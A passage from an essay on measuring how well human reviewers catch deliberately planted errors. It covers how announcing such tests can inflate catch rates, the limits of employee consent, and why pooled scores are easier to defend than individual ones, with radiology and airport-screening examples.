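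Telling radiologists about the planted errors may make them more careful and so raise the measured catch rate. That is welcome if the aim is to maintain attention. If the hospital wants to know how radiologists behave when nobody is testing them, it needs to audit reports finished before the announcement. If it later stops planting errors, it can't assume that the measured rate still holds.

Employees' consent is also less free than it looks when they could lose their job for refusing, so it matters what the employer does with the scores. From pooled results, an employer can learn that a department overlooks omissions, or that a new interface has lowered the catch rate, without exposing anyone. Individual scores are harder to defend. At the European airport, it took an average of 214 fictional weapons per screener to get a score reliable enough for decisions about one person. An office that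 plants one error in a thousand drafts will hardly ever collect that many results for each reviewer.
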